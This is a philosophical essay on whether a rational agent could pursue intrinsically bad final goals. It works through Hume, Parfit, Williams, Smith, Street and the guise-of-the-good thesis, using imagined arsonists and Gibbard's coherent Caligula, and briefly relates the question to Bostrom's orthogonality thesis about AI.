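# Can a Rational Agent Have Intrinsically Bad Final Goals? Kant on Radical Evil, Frankfurt on Love, and Misaligned AI

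## What it means for a final goal to be bad

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a being that reasons well could still devote itself to something bad. On J. L. Mackie's reading, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Plato thought that anyone who knew the good would pursue it, whatever else he wanted. On that view, someone who pursues bad ends has failed to understand something, and a good enough argument could in principle correct him. Other philosophers regard reasoning as a skill that serves any purpose, a poisoner's as well as a doctor's. If they are right, a person could be wicked without misunderstanding anything. The dispute has recently spread to artificial intelligence, where it bears on whether a machine that reasons very well would automatically have decent goals.

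Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different things. Someone who answers yes with a careful poisoner in mind and someone who answers no can both be right, if the second person uses "rational" only for those who respond properly to all reasons, including moral ones, which excludes the poisoner by definition. The phrase "radical evil" has also changed meaning. Chignell (2019) observes in *Evil, Unintelligibility, Radicality* that most people now use it for exceptional wickedness, although Kant, who coined it, meant something common.

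### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to bring about something else. For a man who buys petrol to burn down a library, getting the petrol is an instrumental goal, because he wouldn't buy it if he could have the fire without it. We can find someone's final goals by asking what he wants each thing for until there is no further answer.

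To call a final goal *bad* is to bring in another distinction. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns that philosophers often run two contrasts together. The contrast between ends and means concerns how somebody values a thing. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns where the thing's value comes from, whether from itself or from elsewhere. Badness divides in the same way. "Final" describes the arsonist's attitude to the fire, while "intrinsically bad" describes the fire. An intrinsically bad final goal is therefore one whose object is bad in itself, whatever the agent thinks of it, and he may think it splendid. (A reader who holds that the loss of books is bad only because of what it does to readers may put a sleeping caretaker in the building. The suffering of another person is about as clear a case of something bad in itself as anyone could ask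 for.)

### Two kinds of rationality, and intelligence

Instrumental rationality is skill and consistency in choosing means to the ends one already has. It is one of the requirements that philosophers call structural, which concern whether a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose a man intends to burn the library tonight and believes that he must first buy petrol, but does not intend to buy any. His attitudes clash, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that one can detect such a clash without knowing whether the end is worth pursuing. A man who intends to build a library but does not intend to order the bricks he believes he needs has the same fault.

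Substantive rationality is a standard for judging the ends themselves. On the usual account, being substantively rational means responding to the reasons one has. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may have perfectly coherent attitudes, but he falls short of this standard because he has strong reasons to keep his money.

Stephen Darwall argued that adopting a bad end does not by itself give someone a reason to take the means to it. In his example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that using a cleaver is the most violent way, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is plainly irrational, because these attitudes are incoherent. But it doesn't follow that Jo has a reason to use the cleaver, since Jo could also become coherent by giving up the plan to kill Jay. If adopting an end did create reasons for the means, anybody could create reasons for an atrocity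 just by adopting an atrocious end. An arsonist can therefore make no mistake in choosing means to an end and still have no good reason to strike the match.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, hold that rationality is only coherence. They accept that people ought to do what the balance of reasons supports, but they do not call a failure to do so irrational. Philosophers dispute how much of this disagreement is only about the word "rational", but the definition affects whether an agent with bad goals can count as rational. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if practical rationality is only instrumental rationality, then it is not always rational to be moral.

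Intelligence differs from both instrumental and substantive rationality. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is close to instrumental rationality, but skill comes in degrees, whereas an agent either meets a requirement of coherence or breaches it. A brilliant planner may fail to do what his own plan requires, and an unintelligent person with one modest aim may be entirely consistent. Intelligence is even further from substantive rationality. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and claims only that the man need not lack intelligence.

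Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from the general intelligence of human beings, who can also reflect on a goal and revise it. It is fairly easy to believe that an agent with plenty of instrumental intelligence might have a dreadful goal, but the same claim about general intelligence is much bolder and needs its own argument.

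### Four arsonists

Suppose that four men each burn down the library, with equal competence. The zealot believes that the burning is good, because he thinks the books are corrupt and a world without them is better in itself. The spectacle-seeker knows that the burning is bad but wants to see the flames. The diabolical arsonist wants to burn the library *because* burning it is bad, and he would lose interest if somebody convinced him that it deserved to burn. The amoral arsonist has no view about good and bad at all, and just wants the library gone.

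These figures fairly closely match the types of wickedness that the philosophers Ronald Milo and Stanley Benn describe, which Barry compares in *Wickedness Redux*. Milo's "perverse" wrongdoer, like Benn's "conscientious" one, thinks he is doing right. In "preferential" wickedness, a person knows he is acting wrongly, but another desire outweighs his desire to act well. "Satanic" wickedness is evil for evil's sake, and amorality is the absence of any moral principle that covers the act.

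Hardly anyone would deny that zealots exist and that their beliefs and plans may be very coherent, but it is an open question whether a zealot's mistake counts against his rationality. In an example of Broome's, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet she is not irrational if she eats it. If moral reasons work in the same way, a zealot whose whole upbringing and evidence pointed towards the fire could be wrong without being irrational, while one who had refused to listen would not have this excuse. Benn made a similar allowance for imagined Aztec priests who sacrificed innocent people and had no access to humane principles, but not for Hitler, who did have access to them.

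It is not obvious that the spectacle-seeker's final goal is bad. If a bonfire of scrap timber would please him just as well, then his final goal is to see a large fire. That goal is harmless, and what is bad is his willingness to harm other people to achieve it. If only the library will do, because part of his pleasure comes from watching something precious be destroyed, then the object of his final goal is bad in itself, and he knows it. In both cases he can be coherent, as long as he thinks the sight is worth doing wrong for. If he instead believes that, all things considered, he ought not to burn the library, but does it anyway, he suffers from weakness of will, which even philosophers who equate rationality with coherence can fault.

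Philosophers dispute whether the diabolical arsonist is possible. Some hold that nobody can aim at a thing without seeing something good in it. If they are right, answering "no" when asked whether a rational agent could have the arsonist's goal means that no such man could exist, while answering "no" about the spectacle-seeker's goal means that such men exist but reason badly. An argument for one of these denials does not support the other.

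Other people would call the amoral arsonist's goal bad, but he does not think of it in those terms. By the instrumental standard, he can clearly have this goal and be rational. By the substantive standard, it depends on whether moral considerations are reasons for him even though he has no notion of them. It seems that a goal can be bad without making the person who has it evil. Barry remarks that animals and young children probably lack moral concepts altogether, and that it would be odd to regard them as evil.

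### Indifference, subordination and hostility

The word "amoral" is used for two different kinds of people. Milo's amoral agent makes no moral judgement about what he does. In debates about motivation, an "amoralist" is someone who apparently judges his act wrong but is unmoved by that judgement, so his indifference to morality doesn't come from ignorance.

Suppose three men each plan to burn a building, which would wrong someone. One is indifferent to morality, one ranks it below his pleasure, and one is hostile to it. We can tell them apart by offering each an empty warehouse that is awaiting demolition and would burn just as well. The man who ranks morality below his pleasure chooses the warehouse, because he gives some weight to the wrong and can now avoid it without losing any pleasure. The indifferent man burns whichever building is nearer. The hostile man refuses the warehouse because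 burning it would wrong nobody. Barry thinks that such differences affect how bad a person is, and that someone with even a weak desire to act rightly is better than someone with none.

This kind of hostility requires moral knowledge, since someone who chooses acts because they are wrong must know which acts are wrong. Chignell describes an attitude that goes further, the refusal to acknowledge that certain people have any moral standing. He compares ordinary wrongdoing to making a bad or illegal move in chess, and he compares this refusal to crushing the opponent's pieces and upending the table.

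### Would knowing the truth be enough?

Whether an arsonist would stop setting fires if he came to know the moral truth depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

Moral realism is roughly the view that moral judgements can be true or false and that some are true. If realism is correct, the zealot is mistaken about the burning much as he might be mistaken about an ordinary fact.

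Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily gives a person some motive against it. On this view, nobody can sincerely think that he ought not to burn the library and have no motive against burning it. Internalists point out that people's motives usually change when they change their minds about what is right, and that a necessary connection would explain why.

Moral externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. They hold that a moral judgement moves a person only together with a desire, such as the desire to do what is right, which most people have and some may lack. They cite as evidence the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them.

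Metaethicists are more divided over moral motivation than over moral realism. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism. On moral motivation, about 41 per cent favoured internalism and about 45 per cent favoured externalism.

Realism and internalism together imply that there are moral truths and that whoever accepts them has a motive to comply, but they do not guarantee good conduct. The spectacle-seeker judges, correctly and sincerely, that burning the library is wrong. Internalism implies that he has some motive to stop, but he wants to see the flames more, so he burns it. Internalists do not dispute that this can happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation, contemporary philosophers all seem to agree that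 moral motives are not ordinarily overriding, and internalists usually add that depression or weakness of will can defeat them. Only the very strong view that Mackie found in Plato, that knowledge of the good overrules every contrary inclination, implies that the spectacle-seeker would not burn the library.

If internalism is true, the zealot's sincere judgement that the burning is right gives him a motive to burn, which makes matters worse. The amoral arsonist makes no moral judgement that could motivate him. When the indifferent man recites that arson is wrong, internalists answer that he does not mean it, has not grasped the concept, or (in R. M. Hare's phrase) uses "wrong" only in inverted commas. Dung objects that this answer settles only whether such an agent has made a genuine moral judgement, and leaves the agent as free as before to do harm. Dung is concerned with superintelligent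 machines, but the objection applies equally to a human arsonist.

Immanuel Kant, Harry Frankfurt, Nick Bostrom and David Hume all help explain bad ends, but their views mostly apply to different arsonists. Kant's account of radical evil fits the spectacle-seeker, who puts his own satisfaction before the moral law. Kant denied that any human being could be the diabolical arsonist. Frankfurt, who disagreed with Kant about the authority of morality, traced final ends to what a person loves. His account also applies to the spectacle-seeker if that man loves the destruction itself. Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals vary independently applies most directly to the amoral arsonist. He proposed it with artificial minds in view, and one of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Hume's challenge applies to all four arsonists, because he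 doubted that reason could find fault with any final goal.

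## Whether reason can judge final ends: Hume and his critics

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the old idea that a virtuous life is a victory of reason over passion. By "passion" he meant any desire or emotion, even a mild one. He thought reasoning could correct people's beliefs about the world and about how to get what they want, but not what they ultimately want, however dreadful it may be.

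### Hume's argument

Hume held that reasoning discovers truth and falsehood, and that it takes two forms. Demonstration, as in mathematics, works out the relations between ideas, while probable reasoning uses experience to find out what causes what. He argued that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn how much will clear his debts, but if he didn't care about his debts, the total wouldn't move him to act. Nor does learning that one thing causes another move someone who cares about neither. Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and that reasoning only directs it.

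Hume then argued that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. The supposed struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between two passions. In this context, he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

So far the argument concerns what moves people. A critic could accept all of it and still think some desires unreasonable, just as a belief can be unreasonable although nobody ever acts on it. Hume had a further argument to close this gap:

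1. Only something that can be true or false can be contrary to reason.
2. Truth and falsehood belong to ideas that represent things, and an idea is false when it does not match what it represents.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. Therefore no passion is contrary to reason.

Hume supported his claim that passions represent nothing by comparing anger with thirst, sickness and being more than five feet tall. A man's height does not represent anything, so it cannot be inaccurate.

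Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. A man may fear something that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end because he has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases the mistake is in the belief, and the passion ends as soon as he recognises the mistake. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it once a friend convinces him that it isn't. Reasoning can also create or remove a desire for a means. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, summarise Hume as arguing that a passion can never rationally be derived, but this is true only of desires for final ends.

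Hume wrote that where no false belief is involved, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger. In two less often quoted examples, he said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, and of preferring what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. Hume was therefore not defending selfishness, because by his test absurd self-sacrifice and imprudence are as free from errors of reason as monstrous egoism.

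Hume also thought that people have bad final goals. He said that when someone injured him, he often wanted that person to come to harm, "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". Because he traced moral disapproval to sentiment, he could be horrified by a man who would let the world perish to protect his finger, even though reason does not condemn the man's preference. Frankfurt later agreed that such a man need not be making a logical mistake, but still thought him crazy.

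Hume explained why the view he attacked seems so natural. Some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm and produce hardly any feeling. Reasoning also produces hardly any, so people confuse the two. A man who is about to hit his son but stops himself may believe that reason restrained him, when according to Hume it was affection.

### Two weak points

Anger seems to be about something. A man is angry *at* his neighbour *for* felling a tree, whereas being five feet tall isn't directed at anything. Most philosophers now accept that desires have objects, and they repair Hume's argument with a different contrast. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a shopper with a list, and a detective who follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake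 is in the shopping. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's. The amoral arsonist's desire that the library should burn is not false just because the library is still standing. Hume can therefore accept that passions represent something and still hold that they cannot be false.

Hume's assumption that only falsehood is contrary to reason is harder to defend. The would-be arsonist believes he needs petrol to burn down the library but does not intend to buy any. He has no false belief about petrol or libraries, so by Hume's test he does nothing contrary to reason, yet nearly everyone would say that he does. Intentions are neither true nor false, so if his are irrational, being rational requires more than avoiding falsehood.

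For this reason most modern followers of Hume hold a more demanding view than his, on which reason condemns incoherence as well as false belief, but nothing else. The claim that it condemns nothing else now needs its own defence, because the argument about representation no longer establishes it. A critic may now hope that the demand for coherence, taken seriously enough, will rule out some bad ends.

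### A consistent destroyer

Suppose two people can influence the future of a town. The benefactor wants it to flourish, and the destroyer wants it in ruins, for no further reason. The numbers below show how much each values the possible outcomes. The destroyer's numbers are the benefactor's with the sign reversed.

| Outcome | Benefactor | Destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| The town flourishes | 10 | −10 |
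| Nothing changes | 4 | −4 |
| The town lies in ruins | 0 | 0 |
| An even chance of flourishing or ruin | 5 | −5 |

The value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the benefactor, the even gamble is worth (½ × 10) + (½ × 0) = 5, which is more than the 4 he assigns to no change, so he gambles. For the destroyer, it is worth (½ × −10) + (½ × 0) = −5, which is less than −4, so he leaves the town alone. In this choice, the benefactor takes an even risk of ruining the town, while the destroyer keeps it safe. The destroyer is cautious because, compared with no change, ruin would be a gain of 4 for him and flourishing would be a loss of 6.

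If the chance of flourishing falls to 40 per cent, the gamble is worth 4 to the benefactor and −4 to the destroyer, and both are indifferent between gambling and leaving things as they are. Below 40 per cent, the destroyer gambles and the benefactor refuses.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks gambles by their expected value, on some scale of numbers, exactly when his preferences satisfy certain conditions. In words, the usual four are:

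- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, he likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to him as B.
- Independence: if he prefers A to B, he still prefers A when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

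The destroyer satisfies all four. He can compare any two options because the benefactor can, and he always gives the opposite answer. He ranks ruin first, then no change, the even gamble and flourishing. This reverses the benefactor's ranking, and reversing a transitive ranking leaves it transitive. The gamble with a 40 per cent chance of flourishing satisfies continuity for both men. To test independence, offer each man a choice between a half chance of the even gamble and a half chance of no change, with certain ruin in the other half of each option. The benefactor values these options at 2.5 and 2, so he still prefers the one that contains the gamble. The destroyer values them at −2.5 and −2, so he still prefers the one that contains no change.

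The minus signs have no significance of their own, because the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero on the Celsius scale. We could add 10 to each of the destroyer's numbers and he would make all the same choices. Reversing the sign of every number would produce an agent with the opposite preferences. If a set of preferences satisfies the axioms, so does its reverse. We cannot use the axioms to judge which of the two agents has decent aims, because they concern only how an agent's preferences fit together.

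John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), argued that the axioms are less neutral about ends than they look. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. This seems to breach transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when he has turned down the mountains but all right when he has turned down Rome, so these are two different outcomes and his preferences are not circular. But if people may divide up outcomes whenever it suits them, nobody can breach transitivity. To prevent this, we have to decide which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. Broome concluded that reason sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between two things, whatever he feels.

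This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that rationality is purely a matter of form, but it does not show that wanting to destroy the town is irrational. The difference between a flourishing town and a ruined one is large enough to justify a preference if anything is, and the destroyer can explain his preference without relying on fine distinctions.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, by contrast, does seem to rely on a difference that could not justify a preference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit stipulated that the man makes no ordinary mistake. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anybody would. Parfit argued that the preference is irrational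 because it draws an arbitrary line between pains that are exactly alike. If Parfit was right, Hume was wrong, because a desire can be contrary to reason without resting on a false belief.

Sharon Street, who takes Hume's side in this dispute, defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell sets out her defence and answers it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street pointed out that if the man minds Tuesday's pain while he is feeling it, he will arrange an agonising operation on Monday for the next day, then try to get out of it after midnight. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, which makes it hard to say who is being unreasonable. She therefore imagined a steadier character, Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday and notices it with the detachment of a monk walking over hot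 coals. She argued that Indy no longer seems obviously irrational when we picture him in detail.

Chappell objects that Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. He may just prefer to have his pains when they won't distress him, which is sensible. Chappell therefore proposes a test in which Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will first make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment cannot protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

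The test shows that Indy seemed sane largely because his Tuesdays were not so bad. It doesn't identify a mistake in someone who knowingly chooses the worse suffering, and on this point Chappell relies on intuition. Most people share the intuition, but it is difficult to turn into a principle. Nearly everyone would prefer a more painful operation in the past to a less painful one in the future. Podgorski (2025) observes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that people ordinarily approve of some ways of caring about time and disapprove of others, and that the difference is surprisingly hard to justify.

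Even if Parfit was right that it is arbitrary to care about one's future pain except on Tuesdays, the destroyer's goal need not be arbitrary. He can want every town ruined, whatever the day, and so treat like cases alike. To fault him, Parfit needed the stronger claim that the townspeople's suffering gives everyone a reason not to cause it, including people who do not care about them.

### Whether rational people would come to want the same things

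In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives he already has. These include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling, as well as simple desires. Deliberation may correct his beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. It may also involve imagination, as when somebody who wants an entertaining evening pictures various evenings and discovers what would entertain him. A person's reasons may therefore be very different from what he now thinks they are, but they always depend on his existing motives.

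Williams argued that if something is a reason for a person, it must be possible for him to act on it, and the reason would then help to explain what he did. But Williams could not see how reasoning could bring a person to care about something if nothing in his existing motives could lead him to care about it. Hypnosis or a blow on the head might make him care, but that would not show that he had a reason beforehand.

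In a later essay, Williams described a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. In Williams's view, other people can call him selfish and brutal, among other things, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her. But if nothing in his motives would support a change, they cannot truthfully say that he has a reason to be nicer. Williams thought that people who insist he has such a reason are mostly trying to make their criticism sound as if it reveals confusion in the man's thinking.

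Michael Smith accepted much of this in *The Moral Problem* (1994) but drew a different conclusion. On his account, a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of himself would want him to do in his actual situation. That fully rational version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. He has also made his desires coherent and unified by working back and forth between particular desires and general ones that would make sense of them. For example, someone who wants to help a particular beggar and a particular neighbour may come to want to help people in need, and then notice others he has been ignoring.

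Smith claimed that if everybody completed this process, they would all have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If Smith is right, the destroyer's desire to ruin the town would not survive full reflection, so if he still has it, he has not finished thinking. Smith pointed out that moral argument has produced a good deal of agreement, and that much stubborn disagreement obviously comes from people deferring to religious or other authorities. He also discussed a successful criminal who believes that he has reason to get rich however much it harms others. Smith accused this man of intellectual arrogance, because almost everybody disagrees with him and he ignores their arguments.

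The accusation fits criminals who refuse to listen, but not one who has listened patiently for years and kept the same desires. The agreement that Smith cites also comes from human beings, who mostly start with some sympathy for one another, so it is weak evidence about someone who starts with none. The destroyer can unify his desires as thoroughly as the benefactor can. If he wants several particular towns in ruins, reflection may lead him to a general desire for ruin, and nothing in the idea of coherence explains why he should come to want something else instead.

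Smith held that when people talk about reasons, they assume that desires would converge, but he did not claim to have proved that they would. If the assumption is false, he thought, there are no reasons of the kind people have in mind, and ordinary talk about reasons is mistaken. Williams would not draw that conclusion, because he held that reasons that vary with people's motives are the only reasons there are.

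In an earlier paper, Korsgaard pointed out that Williams had assumed, without showing it, that deliberation can only begin from motives that differ from one person to another. If all rational beings can be moved by a moral principle simply because they are rational, then the brutal husband can be too, and by Williams's own test he has a reason to treat his wife better. Kant held that all rational beings can be moved in this way, a view discussed in the section "Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality".

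### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard gave the hardest case for the view that a person's reasons depend on their own point of view. He imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows what his victims feel. He isn't taking revenge, and he doesn't believe they deserve to suffer. None of his other values conflicts with torturing them, and no amount of reflection would change his mind.

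*Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of one of Street's articles, explains that on her view a person has a reason to do something if doing it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about what matters. A father who thinks that he should beat his son, and also that nobody should hurt the weak, must give up one of these judgements. Caligula's judgements do not conflict in this way, so Street accepts that he has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so.

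Street softens this conclusion in several ways. Actual cruel people are rarely like Caligula. They love somebody, want admiration, or tell themselves that their victims deserved it, and scrutiny could expose conflicts among these attitudes. An ideally coherent Caligula would be so unlike us that he would in effect be an alien. Other people's own values would still give them excellent reasons to lock him up, whether or not he agreed. Street also suggests that much of our resistance to the conclusion comes from the phrase "moral reason". We may be right to refuse to say that he has a *moral* reason to torture, but that leaves open what he has most reason to do overall.

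Realists like Parfit think this concedes far too much. In their view, the fact that an act would cause agony counts against it for everybody, whatever they want. They are more certain of this than of any philosophical theory about where reasons come from, so if a theory implies that Caligula should go ahead, they reject the theory. Street, however, thinks their certainty expresses the humane values they happen to have. She had argued in an earlier paper (2006) that natural selection strongly shaped what humans value. If some truths about value do not depend on anybody's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us to them, unless knowing them helped our ancestors reproduce. She thought it simpler to suppose that caring for one's children, for example, helped them reproduce whether or not it was independently valuable.

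Realists have a better argument, which compares ends with beliefs. Imagine a man who has seen the sun rise every morning and is sure that it will not rise tomorrow, because he expects every pattern to break. He can arrange his degrees of belief so that they obey the laws of probability, and he can explain away each new sunrise. He makes no error of logic, but most people would call him unreasonable. If coherence is not enough to make beliefs reasonable, it is not obvious why it should be enough for ends. A follower of Hume can reply that the sunrise at least proves this man's prediction wrong, whereas nothing need prove Caligula wrong, since his victims scream as he expects. Hume himself might have accepted the comparison and used it against the realists, since he doubted that reason supports our expectations about the future in the first place. That reply is much harder to accept, because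 anyone who gives it can no longer say that the man is unreasonable.

Other defenders of Street's position try to preserve more of what people ordinarily say. Sommavilla de Souza Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, combines it with non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, the sentence "Caligula has no reason to torture" expresses the same claim whoever uses it, but the claim may be true relative to one person's standpoint and false relative to another's. Caligula and a humane speaker can then contradict each other while both speak truly. This explains how they can disagree, but it does not show that Caligula is making a mistake, as the realist wanted.

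### No error of fact or logic

The case stipulates that Caligula makes no error of fact, but whether he does depends on what counts as a fact. If it is a fact that other people's agony counts against causing it, and Caligula does not believe this, a realist can say that he is in error. To avoid settling the dispute by definition, we have to limit the stipulation to facts that both sides recognise, about what torture does to people and how it feels, all of which Caligula can know.

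Adding facts about value to the list may not be enough for the realist. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), agrees with Timothy Williamson that realism about value requires little, or at least no more than realism about other high-level properties. But he thinks realists have wanted something more, which he describes with Gibbard's phrase "conclusive to-be-doneness". Caligula might agree that torture is bad but regard this as one more truth about torture, with no bearing on what he does. To establish that he has made an error of reason, the realist must also show that reason requires a person who recognises this truth to be guided by it.

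Hume's followers can agree with realists that Caligula is cruel, that his victims' pain is as real as anyone's, and that other people should stop him. They disagree only about whether his cruelty is a failure of reason. Caligula understands exactly what his victims will suffer, treats it as a point in favour of torturing them, and is consistent in everything else he believes and wants. Realists hold that he has responded wrongly to the suffering itself, and that this is a failure of reason even though no further evidence or inference would correct it. Hume's followers hold that he has reasoned as well as anyone can and that the fault lies in his desires.

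## Whether an agent must see some good in what it aims at

According to an old thesis, nobody can aim at something without seeing some good in it. Philosophers call this the guise of the good, after a medieval formula that people desire whatever they desire *sub specie boni*, under the appearance of the good. On this view, Gibbard's Caligula could not torture anyone on purpose unless he saw something good in it, as he does when he counts other people's pain as a reason to cause it. Hume's critics hoped to exclude some final goals by the standards of good reasoning, but the guise of the good would exclude some even for people who reason badly, because it is a claim about what it is to want something.

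### A weak form and a strong form

Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* lists several points on which defenders of the thesis usually agree. Seeing something as good means seeing it as worth doing or having, whether because it is pleasant, beautiful, useful, morally right or just the lesser evil. The agent himself must see it that way, though he may be entirely wrong. The thesis implies that everything people want seems good to them, but something can seem good to them without their wanting it.

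The weak form of the thesis is that the agent sees his end as good in some respect. The strong form is that he sees it as good overall, or as the best thing to do overall. A smoker who thinks he ought not to have another cigarette, but lights one to satisfy his craving, fits the weak form and is a counterexample to the strong one.

Korsgaard defended an especially strong version in a 1986 article on Kant. She argued that rational agents take their ends to be objectively good, by which she means that reasons valid for every rational being justify them. Since she also thinks that such reasons never conflict with duty, her view implies that rational agents always take themselves to be acting rightly. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* objects that nobody could then act against duty except by mistake, and recommends abandoning the view. Her view would rule out the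 spectacle-seeker, because he burns the library knowing that it is wrong. The weak form allows for him, since he finds the flames beautiful.

The good that an agent sees need not be moral. Wright (2020), in *No Sympathy for the Devil*, mentions convenience, efficiency and peacefulness as examples of non-moral goods, and points out that someone can therefore accept the thesis but reject moral internalism.

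### Plato and Aquinas

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues against Meno that nobody wants bad things. People who mistake bad things for good ones want what they take to be good. People who recognise a thing as bad know that it will harm them and make them miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, regards this as a somewhat dubious claim about human psychology. The argument also covers only what is bad for the person who wants it, so Caligula could agree that nobody wants to be miserable and still make other people miserable.

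In the *Protagoras*, Socrates goes further and claims that nobody takes a worse course when he believes a better one is open to him. This strong form implies that weakness of will never happens.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that the will can only pursue what a person apprehends as good, whether or not it really is good. He allowed that people knowingly choose evil as a means to some good, or accept it because it comes with one, but he denied that anybody makes evil their chief aim. Willows (2022) argues that modern philosophers on both sides overlook why Aristotle and Aquinas believed this. Aristotle and Aquinas equated goodness with actuality, so that whatever exists is good to the extent that it exists, and there is no purely bad thing for anyone to want. Kant discussed the thesis as an old formula of the schools, and the section "Kant's account of radical evil" considers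 whether he accepted it. Anyone who doubts the older metaphysics needs a different argument for the thesis. Elizabeth Anscombe is usually credited with one, though Orsi notes that scholars dispute whether she held the thesis.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's own reason. Boswell discusses a man who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. These may explain his kneeling, but he has no answer to Anscombe's question, so in her sense he has no reason for kneeling.

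Anscombe applied the same idea to wanting. In her example, someone says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud. It might symbolise something or be delightful to touch, or he might long to have something of his own. Anscombe called an answer of this kind a desirability characterisation. Once he has given one, such as "it's pleasant", it makes no sense to go on asking what the good of it is. If he can't give one, other people can't understand what he means by saying that he wants the mud.

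The destroyer in the previous section wants the town in ruins for no further reason. By Anscombe's standard, he doesn't need a further purpose, because no final goal has one, but he must be able to say what is good about ruins, for example that they are quiet.

Anscombe also limited which answers are acceptable. A person may be wrong to think that the mud is pleasant, but the feature he mentions must really be a form of good, as pleasure is. Other people's agony is not, so strictly, Gibbard's Caligula would not make sense until he added something such as that torturing people made him feel powerful. Most later defenders drop this limit. According to Orsi, they let the agent's own conception settle what counts as good, so they can make sense of Caligula without a further reason of this kind.

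The weak point in Anscombe's argument is the step from what other people can understand to what a person can want. Suppose the man who wants mud cannot say why he wants it, but he digs some up, washes a saucer for it and guards it from the rain. It would be odd to deny that he wants it. A defender can reply that he is acting from compulsion, not for reasons, since even he sees no point in what he does. This is plausible, but it limits the thesis to people who act for reasons, and Anscombe herself accepted that people sometimes act intentionally for no particular reason.

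### Wanting what one thinks bad

Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), attacked the assumption that people are attracted to things exactly as much as they think them good. He described a politician who once longed to help people who were suffering but no longer wants to, though he still sees how much good he could do. Tiredness, illness and despair often have this effect. The case is lifelike, but it shows only that people do not want everything they think good, which is compatible with the thesis that an agent must see some good in what it aims at.

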